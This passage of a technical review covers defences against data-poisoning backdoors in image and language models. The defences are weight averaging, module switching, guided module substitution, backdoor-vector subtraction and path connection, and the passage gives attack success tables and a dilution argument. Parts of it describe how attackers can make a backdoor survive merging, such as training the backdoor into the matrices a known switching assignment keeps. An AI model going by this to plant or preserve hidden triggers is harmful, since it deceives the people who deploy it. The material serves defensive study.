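| CIFAR-10 | above 99 | above 99 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.5 | 63.6 | not given | 3.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 70.8 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 21.9 |

More of the backdoor remained in the transformer than in the ResNet on every dataset. Clean accuracy did not show whether the repair had worked. In a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one epoch, close to the 80.2% of a clean network, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. This attack would be a useful test for layer merging, which also works on fully connected layers in a transformer.

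## Averaging the weights of several models

Unlike fine-tuning and layer merging, the weight averaging (WAG) that Arora and colleagues proposed in 2024 involves no training. The defender takes the suspect model, with weights $w_p$, and $n-1$ others, and sets every weight to its mean:

$$w_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(w_p+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}w_k\Big)$$

The other models don't have to be benign. They can contain backdoors of their own, provided these respond to different triggers.

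### The dilution argument

Arora and colleagues explain the effect by numbers: in the merged model, each backdoor is in a minority. Suppose that all the models start from the same pretrained weights $w_0$, that fine-tuning for the shared task adds roughly the same change $c$ to each, and that the attacker's poisoned data adds a further change $v$ to one of them. Then

$$w_{\text{avg}}=\frac{(w_0+c+v)+(n-1)(w_0+c)}{n}=w_0+c+\frac{v}{n}$$

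Averaging the weights of $n$ models keeps the weight change for their shared task at full size, but shrinks the change from a backdoor in only one model to $1/n$ of its size. If the other models have different backdoors, those shrink by the same factor.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much shrinking is enough. Assume that a network's scores change in proportion to its weights. For some input, every model scores the correct class 4 points above the attacker's target class, and in the backdoored model the trigger adds 10 points to the target. On its own, the backdoored model chooses the target by 6 points. Averaged with one benign model, the trigger adds only 5 points, which still beats the lead of 4. With two benign models it adds 3.3, and the attack fails. More generally, if $m$ of the $n$ models respond to the trigger with strength $B$, and the correct class leads by $L$,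 the attack succeeds when

$$\frac{m}{n}\,B>L$$

In a real test set the lead varies between inputs, so some inputs recover before others and the ASR can take any intermediate value.

Real networks aren't linear in their weights, but the approximation is reasonable in at least one place. When fine-tuning changes two weight matrices by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$, their product changes by

$$W_2\,\Delta W_1+\Delta W_2\,W_1+\Delta W_2\,\Delta W_1$$

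Averaging two models averages the first two terms exactly, but not the third. Li and colleagues measured these terms for a pair of attention matrices in each layer of RoBERTa-large, and the third was less than 4% of the size of the first two. Their measurement doesn't include the activation functions or any errors that build up over the model's 24 layers.

*BadJudge* (2025), which studies language models that grade other models' answers, describes dilution in terms of a model's internal features. When the compromised model has a large share in the merge, the features of different inputs gather in a cluster that controls the decision. The features spread out again as the compromised model's share falls.

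According to the inequality, averaging can fail if the defender has few models (small $n$), the attacker has trained the backdoor strongly (large $B$), or several models contain the same backdoor ($m$ above 1). There is experimental evidence on each of these conditions.

### How many models it takes

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned six BERT models on the film-review sentences of SST-2 for three epochs each. One was benign, and each of the other five had a different backdoor, planted with 20% poisoning. The table gives the ASR in per cent for different averages of these models.

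| Models in the average | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic | LWS | BITE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 | 95.0 |
| Backdoored and benign (2) | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 | 51.3 |
| All five backdoored (5) | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 | 25.5 |
| All five and benign (6) | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 | 23.1 |
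| Benign model alone | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 | 18.4 |

Averaging five backdoored models produced a much safer model than averaging one backdoored and one benign model, so having more models mattered more here than including a benign one. Every averaged model had a clean accuracy of about 93%, slightly above the backdoored models' mean of 92.4%.

Li and colleagues tested averages of two and three RoBERTa-large models, with the same dataset and poisoning rate. When they averaged the model with the rare-word backdoor with one model that had a different backdoor, the rare-word backdoor's ASR was 56.3%, 63.9% or 74.0%, depending on the partner. With two such partners, it was between 5.9% and 10.8%, close to the benign model's 4.1%. If the ASR had matched the backdoored model's share of the average, it would have been 50% and then 33%. The sudden drop looks more like the threshold in the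 toy example, although it is a coincidence that both thresholds fall between two and three models. In a test on large language models, *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found a slower decline in ASR, from 91.67% with two models to 0% with seven.

Averaging a backdoored model with one benign model is sometimes enough to defeat the attack. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR of WaNet and PhysicalBA in a vision transformer to the benign model's level, but left the ASR of BadNets about nine percentage points above it. On AG News, RoBERTa-large still had an ASR of 65.4% for rare words and 56.6% for the inserted sentence, compared with benign rates of 1.9% and 0.5%.

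The result also depends on which benign models are used. Arora and colleagues averaged the SST-2 model that had the rare-word backdoor with benign models trained on other collections of reviews. The ASR was 99.5% after averaging with the IMDB model, 84.8% with the Yelp model and 78.0% with the Amazon model, compared with 59.3% for a benign model trained on SST-2 itself. Averaging with any two of the IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models lowered the ASR to between 22.3% and 53.8%. Using all three lowered it to 13.1%, with 91.1% clean accuracy.

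One possible reason is that a model trained on long IMDB reviews gives the correct class only a small lead on SST-2's short sentences, which lowers $L$ for the average. Another is that IMDB is a fairly small collection, so training on it may move the weights less. Arora and colleagues didn't test either explanation. A defender can't easily tell from accuracy on clean data that a partner model is a poor choice, because the average with the IMDB model still classified 91.5% of clean sentences correctly.

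They also tried a more realistic case, with eight sentiment models from the Hugging Face hub whose training they knew little about. They averaged a backdoored SST-2 model with each of the 28 possible pairs of these models. The ASR was considerably lower than the backdoored model's, and for BITE it came close to the benign rate.

### Strongly trained backdoors

Arora and colleagues varied the strength of the backdoor by training benign and backdoored BERT models for 3, 6 or 9 epochs, then averaged each backdoored model with each benign one. A backdoored model trained for 9 epochs and a benign model trained for 3 gave an ASR of 67.3%, by far the highest of the nine combinations. The longer training presumably makes $v$ larger, while the benign model contributes less to the shared task.

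Averaging more models should make up for this. In the toy example, a trigger worth 15 points instead of 10 would defeat an average of three models ($15/3=5$) but not an average of four ($15/4=3.75$). Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed training lengths in averages of six models. They tested 200 of the 729 possible combinations, and the ASR varied somewhat but generally stayed near the benign rate.

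The poisoning rate mattered much less. After averaging six models on SST-2, the ASR of LWS was 26.8% with 1% poisoning and 32.0% with 20%, and for rare words it was about 13% at every rate. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, only the highest rate made a clear difference, with the ASR of LWS rising from 16.9% at 10% poisoning to 31.5% at 20%. By contrast, when Min and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on image models, backdoors were harder to remove if very little of the data had been poisoned.

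Averaging a model's weights with those of other models may weaken a backdoor that resists fine-tuning. The RIPPLEs attack alters a pretrained model's weights so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning on clean data. Arora and colleagues applied it to BERT, fine-tuned the result on clean SST-2 data, and then averaged its weights with those of their other backdoored models. They report that this neutralised the attack.

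### Backdoors that several models share

If half the models respond to the same trigger, adding more models in the same proportion shouldn't help, because $m/n$ stays at one half. Li and colleagues tested this on SST-2 by averaging four models, two backdoored with one attack and two with another.

| Attacks | ASR with one model of each | ASR with two models of each |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words and inserted sentence | 56.3 / 7.4 | 56.3 / 7.4 |
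| Rare words and LWS | 74.0 / 50.3 | 74.0 / 50.3 |
| Rare words and syntactic | 63.9 / 29.0 | 63.9 / 29.0 |

The prediction holds, but the identical ASRs suggest that the group may have formed each pair by using one model twice, which would leave the average unchanged because $(2w_a+2w_b)/4=(w_a+w_b)/2$. Separately trained models with the same backdoor would have somewhat different weights, so their average should give slightly different results. If the group did reuse the models, the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well averaging copes with two attackers who train separate models to respond to one trigger.

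Their CIFAR-10 results may include such a case by accident. Averaging reduced PhysicalBA's attack success rate (ASR) to the benign rate of about 10% when the other model was benign or had a WaNet or BATT backdoor. When the other model had a BadNets backdoor, both triggers kept an ASR of 39.5%, or about a third of the non-target images after correcting for the benign rate. Two unrelated triggers are unlikely to have exactly the same ASR, and the two rates also matched under another merging method. The two attacks probably used very similar patches, so each model reinforced the other's backdoor.

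Partial overlap between backdoors may matter for text as well. On RoBERTa-large, averaging a backdoored model with a benign one left an ASR of 43.3% for LWS and 24.9% for the syntactic attack. When Li and colleagues averaged the two backdoored models with each other, the rates were 60.5% and 41.7%. Both attacks reword the sentence and target the label "negative", so each model may have learned to treat oddly worded text in general as a sign of that label.

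### Results against the benign floor

With all six models in the average, Arora and colleagues measured the following mean ASRs over the five attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | No defence | WAG | Benign model | Excess | Clean accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 92.4 / 92.9 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 8.1 | 83.5 / 84.5 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 94.4 / 94.5 |
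| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 11.1 | 89.5 / 88.9 |

Most of the attack success rate (ASR) that remains on OLID is due to the dataset's high floor. Measured by how far ASR exceeds the floor, the weakest result is on QNLI, even though the raw ASR there is only about half that on OLID.

The floor also accounts for most of BITE's high ASR on SST-2, and on the other three datasets its ASR is 0.0 to 5.6 points above the floor. More of the LWS backdoor remains, with an ASR 10.5 points above the floor on SST-2 and 17.5 points above it on QNLI.

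Averaging also worked on two larger language models, Llama-2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. The mean ASR on SST-2 was 17.0% for both, and on QNLI it was 19.0% for Llama-2 and 13.4% for Mistral. Arora and colleagues trained these models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here in two parts of the attention layers. These results may not hold for an attacker who retrains all the weights, because that could change much more of the model.

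In tests on instruction-following models, averaging a backdoored model's weights with those of a benign model was often enough to counter the attack. The success rate of an attack that biases sentiment and toxicity judgements fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for a benign model. For backdoored models from a public detection contest, which produce a fixed harmful text when the input contains the trigger, the success rate fell from 98.5% to 2.0%.

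In the contest models, averaging repaired only part of the damage the attacker had done to general abilities, a drawback that does not appear in the classification results. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the backdoored model scored 45.3, the averaged model 53.0 and the benign model 57.0. A defender who trusts the benign model therefore has little reason to prefer the average.

### Fisher merging and TIES merging

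An ordinary mean gives every model the same influence on every weight. Fisher merging gives more influence to the model for which a weight seems more important:

$$w=\frac{\sum_k F_k\,w_k}{\sum_k F_k}$$

Here $F_k$ measures how sensitive model $k$'s predictions are to that weight, and the defender needs example inputs to estimate it. TIES merging takes each model's changes from the pretrained weights, sets the smallest to zero, chooses the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign.

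When six BERT models were merged, the merging method made little difference on SST-2, where the mean attack success rate was 23.1% for weight averaging (WAG), 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES. TIES was slightly better than WAG on OLID and QNLI and slightly worse on AG News, while Fisher merging was worse than WAG on all four datasets. Arora and colleagues also found that TIES did worse than WAG when the other models in the merge were trained on different review datasets.

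With only two models, TIES can be a much weaker defence than WAG. Li and colleagues merged backdoored RoBERTa-large models with a benign one. When the triggers were rare words on SST-2, the ASR was 39.3% after WAG and 69.2% after TIES. When the trigger was an inserted sentence on AG News, the rates were 56.6% and 93.2%. This is probably because TIES sets small weight changes to zero and leaves them out of the mean. If the backdoor depends on a weight that the benign model barely changed, TIES keeps the backdoored model's change at full size, whereas WAG would halve it. However, TIES did better than WAG against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 10.2% compared with 19.4%.

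### What the defence was compared with, and what it requires

Arora and colleagues compared WAG with four other defences. None of these fine-tunes the finished model on clean data, so the results don't show whether averaging beats fine-tuning. ABL changes the original training so that the model unlearns suspicious examples, while Z-Defense removes such examples from the training set. ONION deletes words that look out of place from each input, and DAN tries to recognise triggered inputs by their internal features. On SST-2, the mean ASR was 54.5% with ABL, 39.6% with Z-Defense, 81.5% with ONION and 29.4% with DAN, compared with 23.1% with WAG. DAN did better than WAG on OLID and QNLI, but Arora and colleagues point out that it needs to know how many of the inputs are poisoned.

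WAG requires models with the same architecture and the same kind of output, because otherwise their weights don't correspond. In practice, the models should also start from the same pretrained weights, as they did in these experiments. Networks trained from different random starting points can order their neurons differently, so averaging them can combine unrelated weights, and the result is usually useless.

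### Backdoors as vectors in weight space

The dilution argument simply assumes a separate change $v$ for the backdoor. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, calculate such a change by subtracting the weights of a clean model from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned for the same task:

$$v=w_{\text{backdoored}}-w_{\text{clean}}$$

The experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Adding $\lambda v$ to the clean model made the ASR rise steeply with $\lambda$, while accuracy stayed about the same. Averaging one backdoored model with nine clean ones amounts to $\lambda=0.1$. At that strength, a BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, as expected from the dilution argument.

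Some triggers, however, exploit weaknesses that the pretrained model already has. Every model fine-tuned from it can respond to such a trigger, so the models that respond are never outnumbered by models that don't. In the same ten-model averages, an attack that uses these triggers and was designed for merging kept an ASR of 27.3% on CIFAR-100 and 84.0% on the ImageNet classes.

If adding $v$ plants a backdoor, subtracting $v$ should remove it, but a defender doesn't know $v$. Pawlak and colleagues instead planted a backdoor of their own, with a plain white square as the trigger, and subtracted its vector from the merged model. This lowered the 84.0% to 66.8%. A stronger subtraction lowered it to 50.7% but also reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. They call the method a simple baseline and not a final solution.

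The idea depends on the finding that the vectors of different attacks point in similar directions, with cosines of 0.50 to 0.67 between the white-box attack and BadNets. Part of that similarity could come from the calculation, because subtracting the same clean model from two otherwise unrelated backdoored models can give vectors with a cosine of about 0.5.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, estimate the vector from the suspect model instead. The defender fine-tunes a copy on triggered images labelled with the target class, which strengthens the backdoor. The difference between the copy and the original gives an estimate $\hat v$, and the repaired model is

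$$w=w_p-\alpha\hat v$$

with $\alpha$ chosen on validation data. They compared this with fine-tuning on CLIP models that had learned a BadNets backdoor from captioned images, and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| Repair of the smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32) | Data used | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 84.5 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary CLIP fine-tuning | 100,000 clean pairs | 13.7 | 51.4 |
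| CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence | 100,000 clean pairs | 4.1 | 51.4 |
| Subtraction, known trigger | 1,500 triggered pairs | 0.4 | 59.3 |
| Subtraction, reconstructed trigger | clean images only | 0.3 | 60.3 |

Subtraction did better on both measures, but the known-trigger version requires information that the other defenders don't have. Reconstructing the trigger is less dependable. On a larger CLIP model it left an ASR of 15.3%, compared with 1.4% for CleanCLIP, although it kept about five points more accuracy. It also can't be used against BadCLIP, because the reconstruction method fails to find that attack's trigger.

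Zhu and colleagues use the same picture in their 2026 work on forgetting. They approximate the backdoor's direction by the difference between backdoored and clean weights, and argue that complete removal requires training that pushes in exactly the opposite direction. Clean examples give plain fine-tuning no reason to do so. Averaging with benign models does it without any estimate of $v$, because under the assumptions of the dilution argument

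$$w_{\text{avg}}-w_p=-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)v$$

With one benign partner the weights move half of the way back along $v$, and with five they move five sixths of the way.

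## Exchanging modules between models instead of averaging them

Averaging leaves a weakened copy of every backdoor in the merged model. With only two models, each backdoor keeps about half its strength, which is often enough for the trigger to work. Module switching, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, instead takes each weight matrix whole from one model or the other. A backdoor may depend on several matrices, such as one that detects the trigger and a later one that responds by raising the target class's score. If the merged model contains only one of them, the backdoor should stop working. The merged model should still perform the ordinary task, because both models learned it from the same pretrained weights.

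### The theorem for two-layer networks

Li and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about networks with two layers and no activation function. Models $i$ and $j$ share the pretrained matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and fine-tuning adds its own changes to each. Ignoring the small product of the two changes, model $i$ outputs

$$f_i(x)=\big(W_2W_1+W_2\,\Delta W_1^i+\Delta W_2^i\,W_1\big)x$$

The two models' outputs differ by $a+b$, where $a$ comes from the first layer and $b$ from the second:

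$$a=W_2(\Delta W_1^j-\Delta W_1^i)x,\qquad b=(\Delta W_2^j-\Delta W_2^i)W_1x$$

The averaged model outputs $f_i(x)+\tfrac12(a+b)$, so its distances from the two source models add up to $|a+b|$. Replacing only the first layer of model $i$ gives $f_i(x)+a$, which is $|a|$ away from model $i$ and $|b|$ away from model $j$. Replacing only the second layer gives $f_i(x)+b$, with the same two distances in reverse. The theorem is therefore

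$$|a+b|\le|a|+|b|$$

which is the triangle inequality. Li and colleagues conclude that switching suppresses backdoors more than averaging does, because the switched models are farther from the backdoored ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The averaged output lies on the straight line between the two source outputs, so the sum of its distances to them is as small as possible. Any other output, including one from a network that produces random numbers, has a sum at least as large.

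Adding the two switched outputs reveals a more serious problem:

$$\big(f_i(x)+a\big)+\big(f_i(x)+b\big)=f_i(x)+f_j(x)=2f_{\text{avg}}(x)$$

Li and colleagues use an equivalent identity to argue that switching preserves ordinary performance, but the identity also holds for triggered inputs. So the two switched models respond to the trigger, on average, exactly as strongly as the averaged model does.

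In the toy example from the previous section, the trigger adds 10 points to the target class, the correct class leads by 4, and the other model is benign. Suppose the first layer of the backdoored model supplies 7 of the 10 points and the second supplies 3. Averaging leaves 5 points, so the attack succeeds. Switching layers produces one model that keeps 7 points and is also vulnerable, and another that keeps 3 and is safe, although both have the same total distance from the source models. If each layer supplies 5 points, both switched models keep 5, so switching has no advantage over averaging.

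In a linear network, switching helps only a defender who can pick the better of the two models. Activation functions could make switching more useful, because a nonlinear backdoor may need both of its parts to work at all. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of small networks with several activation functions and found that switched models moved farther from the backdoor's direction than averaged ones. But they represented the backdoors as random weight changes, without a trigger or a target class, so the simulations can't show whether the attack success rate falls.

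### Searching for an assignment

A transformer block has six large weight matrices: query, key, value and output in the attention part, and two in the feed-forward part. RoBERTa-large has 24 blocks and so 144 matrices, which two models can fill in $2^{144}$ ways, or about $2\times10^{43}$. Li and colleagues give each assignment $s$ a score:

$$F(s)=-A_{\text{intra}}-A_{\text{cons}}-A_{\text{res}}-B_{\text{bal}}+R_{\text{div}}$$

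- $A_{\text{intra}}$ counts adjacent matrices within a block that come from the same model.
- $A_{\text{cons}}$ does the same for connections between neighbouring blocks.
- $A_{\text{res}}$ covers residual connections, which carry a block's output past later blocks. Its weight halves with each block of distance.
- $B_{\text{bal}}$ penalises taking more matrices of one type from one model than from another.
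- $R_{\text{div}}$ counts the different patterns that occur across the blocks.

An evolutionary search starts with random assignments, repeatedly makes random changes to the better ones, and drops those with the lowest scores. Two million generations took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor for two models and 4.3 hours for four. The score doesn't depend on the weights, so the result of one search works for every model with the same layout. The group reused the assignment it found for RoBERTa-large on BERT-large and DeBERTa-v3-large.

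This makes the search reusable, but it also means the search has no information about where a backdoor is. The results suggest the score is a rough guide to ASR. One experiment on SST-2 combined a benign model with one that had the rare-word backdoor. An assignment from a search that stopped early scored −94.2 and left an ASR of 39.4%, the same as averaging. The assignment from the full search scored −75.0 and left an ASR of 12.2%. But on another pair of models, three full searches with scores between −76.5 and −72.0 left mean ASRs of 22.0%, 23.5% and 30.0%.

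The individual rules don't always help either. Dropping the rule on neighbouring blocks raised the mean ASR by 10 to 25 points in three tests, but dropping the rule on adjacent matrices within a block raised it in two tests and lowered it by 10.7 points in the third.

### Choosing between the candidates

With two models, every assignment produces two candidates, because the defender can exchange the roles of the models. Li and colleagues choose between them with 20 to 50 clean examples per class:

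1. For each class, alter a random input until the model assigns it to that class, and record the features in the last layer. Do this for both source models and for their average.
2. Measure how far these artificial features are from those of clean examples of other classes. The class with the greatest total distance is the suspected target.
3. Take the averaged model's artificial features for that class as a reference, and choose the candidate whose features for clean examples of other classes are farthest from it.

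The selection takes less than a minute and, as the linear analysis suggests, strongly affects the result. Over the six possible pairs of four backdoored SST-2 models, averaging left a mean ASR of 40.2%. The switched candidates, two per pair, had a mean of 37.2%, with 32.4% for the chosen ones and 41.9% for the rejected ones. Of the 7.8-point improvement over averaging, exchanging matrices therefore accounts for 3.0 points and choosing the candidate for 4.8. For the rare-word and LWS models, the rejected candidate had an ASR of 72.4%, ten points worse than averaging. The method chose the slightly worse candidate for two of the six pairs.

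### Results with two models

The table gives the ASR on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large in per cent. For two backdoored models, it is the mean over both triggers.

| Models combined | Averaging | Module switching | Benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign and rare words | 39.3 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| Benign and inserted sentence | 5.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Benign and syntactic | 24.9 | 25.5 | 16.5 |
| Benign and LWS | 43.3 | 39.0 | 12.8 |
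| Rare words and inserted sentence | 31.9 | 22.0 | 3.2 |
| Rare words and LWS | 62.2 | 40.4 | 8.5 |
| Rare words and syntactic | 46.4 | 34.1 | 10.3 |
| Inserted sentence and LWS | 29.2 | 25.8 | 7.5 |
| Inserted sentence and syntactic | 20.5 | 19.4 | 9.4 |
| LWS and syntactic | 51.1 | 52.9 | 14.7 |
| Mean | 35.4 | 27.5 | 8.9 |

Module switching did better than averaging on eight of the ten pairs, with clean accuracy between 95.8% and 96.2%, about the same as the source models. But the gains were concentrated in the four pairs that include the rare-word backdoor, where switching lowered the ASR by 17.8 points more than averaging. On the other six pairs, the mean gain was 1.3 points. Even after switching, the ASR for most pairs remained well above the benign rate.

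On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the mean ASR over the same ten combinations fell from 49.2% with averaging to 44.8% with switching. On AG News, it fell from 47.6% to 38.7%. The benign rate on AG News is only 1.0%, so most of these repairs failed to remove the backdoor.

DARE, a merging method that randomly drops some of each model's weight changes and enlarges the rest, had a lower mean on AG News, at 35.3%. With a benign partner, it beat module switching against all four attacks. With two backdoored models, it often left one backdoor intact. For example, after merging the inserted-sentence and LWS models, the two ASRs were 99.6% and 1.2%. DARE would therefore be risky for a defender who doesn't know whether either model is benign.

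For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, switching had the largest advantage over averaging when the combined models had BadNets and PhysicalBA backdoors. The ASR was 39.5% after averaging and 18.5% after switching. With switching, the triggers still sent roughly 9% of non-target images to the target class, after correction for the benign rate. For several other pairs, both methods reduced the ASR to the benign rate.

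Switching can also lower accuracy. On TinyImageNet, it lowered the mean ASR of BadNets and WaNet from 8.6% to 0.4%, but clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 88.2% after averaging. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the same two attacks, the ASRs were practically equal (10.6% for both methods), but switching lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 94.4%. Li's group treats a convolution and its normalisation step as one module in these networks.

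### More models, shared backdoors and less poisoning

Switching modules has almost no advantage over averaging when the defender has a third model. Across four combinations of three backdoored SST-2 models, the mean attack success rate was 14.3% for averaging and 13.8% for switching. Adding a third model therefore helps more than using a better method to combine two.

Li and colleagues expected switching to help more when several models share a backdoor, so they also applied it to the four-model groups from the previous section.

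| Attacks, two models of each | Averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words and inserted sentence | 56.3 / 7.4 | 32.0 / 9.1 |
| Rare words and LWS | 74.0 / 50.3 | 51.1 / 60.3 |
| Rare words and syntactic | 63.9 / 29.0 | 42.4 / 24.2 |

The mean ASR fell in all three groups, although the LWS backdoor became stronger. However, if the group used each model twice, as the averaging results suggest, the four-model assignment is another way of combining two models. Its adjacency rules would count two copies of a backdoored model as different sources and could place their matrices side by side. This might explain why the second group had a mean ASR of 55.7%, compared with 40.4% when switching between one model of each kind.

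The CIFAR-10 result for BadNets and PhysicalBA may be better evidence, because those two backdoors seem to overlap and come from separately trained models.

In another test, two SST-2 models responded to the same rare words but had opposite target labels. Switching modules lowered the mean ASR from 40.2% to 27.4%. This is an easier case than a fully shared backdoor because the two models push the same input towards different answers.

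A lower poisoning rate removed the advantage. The table gives the mean ASR over the three SST-2 pairs that combine rare words with another attack.

| Poisoning rate | Averaging | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| 1% | 45.4 | 46.4 |

At the 1% poisoning rate, switching did worse than averaging on one pair, where the inserted sentence had an attack success rate of 44.4% after switching and 27.2% after averaging. On the other two pairs, switching was only two to three points better, although Li and colleagues describe it as consistently better at all three poisoning rates. This is an important limit on the main results because real attackers may well prefer low rates.

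### Attackers who expect module switching

An attacker who knows the defender's assignment can train the backdoor into only the matrices the defender will take from the attacker's model. Li and colleagues simulated this with the rare-word attack, then combined the resulting model with an inserted-sentence model using assignments from two other searches. The mean ASRs were 14.3% and 31.5%, compared with 34.5% for averaging. The group doesn't report the ASR for the assignment the attacker knew, where the attack should work best. A defender can run a new search and keep the result secret, but would lose that protection by using one of the assignments the group plans to publish.

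Other attacks, such as BadMerging and LoBAM, are designed to survive merging in general. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) studies models merged from several tasks and measures how often a trigger works on tasks other than the attacker's intended one. For BadMerging, this rate rose from 55.6% in the individual models to 69.6% after merging, and for LoBAM it rose from 40.0% to 59.0%. Li and colleagues did not test module switching against either attack.

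### Guided module substitution

The exchange doesn't have to follow a fixed pattern if the defender can estimate where the backdoor is. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes guided module substitution (GMS) for a defender who trained the suspect model on untrusted data and still has some of that data. About 1% of the data can be enough, whereas the post-training defences described so far need none. The defender also needs a proxy, which is one other model for a related task.

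The defender draws two sets of examples from the training data. A random sample represents clean data, although it may contain poisoned examples. The examples that the suspect model classifies with the highest confidence represent triggered data. On these two sets, the defender can estimate how much a substitution lowers the ASR and the clean accuracy, and combine the two into a score. The search then proceeds as follows:

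1. Replace all six matrices in every block with those of the proxy.
2. Try restoring one type of matrix in all the replaced blocks, or all the replaced matrices in one block. Keep the restoration that gives the highest score.
3. Repeat until further restorations stop improving the score or nothing is left to restore.
4. Return the model with the highest score.

For RoBERTa-large, with six types of matrix and 24 blocks, the defender scores at most $30+29+\dots+1=465$ models, which took four minutes on one GPU. Starting with every matrix replaced is cautious, because most of the backdoor is absent at first and can return only through a restoration. This starting point also explains why GMS worked in a test without any poisoned examples to guide it, leaving an ASR of 4.7%.

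The next table gives the mean ASR over four text attacks, followed by the clean accuracy, both in per cent. Each proxy comes from a different dataset, such as IMDB reviews for SST-2.

| Dataset | Suspect model | Proxy alone | Averaging the two | GMS | Benign ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.6 / 95.9 | 9.1 / 89.1 | 64.9 / 94.3 | 6.6 / 91.8 | 8.9 |
| OLID | 98.6 / 85.1 | 50.1 / 84.4 | 58.0 / 84.8 | 44.1 / 84.6 | 39.8 |
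| MNLI | 99.0 / 89.5 | 19.6 / 84.1 | 72.4 / 88.5 | 16.8 / 86.4 | 22.1 |
| AG News | 99.8 / 95.0 | 2.1 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 94.2 | 3.7 / 91.4 | 1.0 |

GMS brought the ASR close to the benign rate on all four datasets, far below the ASR from averaging with the same proxy, but it lost more accuracy than averaging. On SST-2, GMS was only 2.7 points more accurate than the IMDB proxy alone, which had nearly the same ASR. AG News is much better evidence for the method, because the proxy there, trained on BBC news, classified only 70.2% of clean examples correctly, and GMS raised this to 91.4% while keeping the ASR low.

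Tong and colleagues applied GMS to Llama-2 by exchanging the small matrices that LoRA adds. On SST-2, this left a mean attack success rate of 6.7%, and accuracy fell from 96.7% to 91.9%.

GMS tolerates many poisoned examples in the supposedly clean sample, but it can fail abruptly. On AG News, the ASR was 1.4% when 70% of that sample was poisoned and 99.8% when 80% was. GMS also fails when the proxy contains the same backdoor, because the replacement matrices support the same response. The ASR stayed at 100% when both models had the same rare words as triggers, but GMS reduced it to about 7% when the proxy had different trigger words.

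### Comparison with methods that fine-tune

Tong and colleagues compared GMS with PURE, which prunes suspicious attention heads and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, pruning reduced accuracy to 50.9%, about chance. PURE worked better on BERT-base, with a mean ASR of 34.0% and an accuracy of 91.5%. GMS had a lower ASR on that model (16.9%) but also a lower accuracy (87.6%).

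Tong and colleagues also compared GMS with two methods that combine weight mixing with fine-tuning. Fine-mixing mixes the suspect model's weights with the original pretrained weights and then fine-tunes the result. Fine-purifying, a later method, tries to identify the poisoned weights first. On AG News, averaged over two models and two attacks, GMS had an ASR of 3.0% and an accuracy of 89.8%, compared with 24.7% and 88.3% for Fine-mixing and 15.9% and 88.9% for Fine-purifying. Tong and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from their original papers, so the defences did not repair the same trained models. The comparison also leaves out FT-SAM and FST.

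## Combining weights and fine-tuning compared on the same models

The most reliable way to compare weight merging with fine-tuning is to apply both to the same backdoored networks. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) did this four years before Arora and colleagues proposed weight averaging. The 2020 paper's method, path connection, combines two networks with a third set of weights that the defender trains on clean data.

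### A curve between two backdoored networks

Two separately trained networks usually lie far apart in weight space, and networks on the straight line between them often classify badly. Mode connectivity is the finding that a simple curve can join the two while keeping the loss low all along it. Zhao and colleagues use a quadratic Bézier curve. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights of the two networks and $\theta$ for a third set of the same size, the curve is

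$$\phi_\theta(t)=(1-t)^2w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

It starts at the first network ($t=0$) and ends at the second ($t=1$). The defender leaves both ends fixed and trains only $\theta$, so that the average loss on clean data along the curve is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\big[L(\phi_\theta(t))\big]$$

At each training step, the defender draws a random $t$, builds the network at that point, computes its loss on clean images and adjusts $\theta$. After training, the defender picks one value of $t$ and keeps that network.

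In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues put a white block in the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images and trained two networks on the resulting data, so both endpoint networks had the same backdoor. Plain averaging would not be expected to help here, because in the dilution argument $m/n$ is 1 when every model responds to the trigger, and the backdoor keeps its full strength.

A short calculation shows what path training adds. If $\theta$ is the midpoint $(w_1+w_2)/2$, the curve becomes a straight line,

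$$\phi_\theta(t)=(1-t)\,w_1+t\,w_2$$

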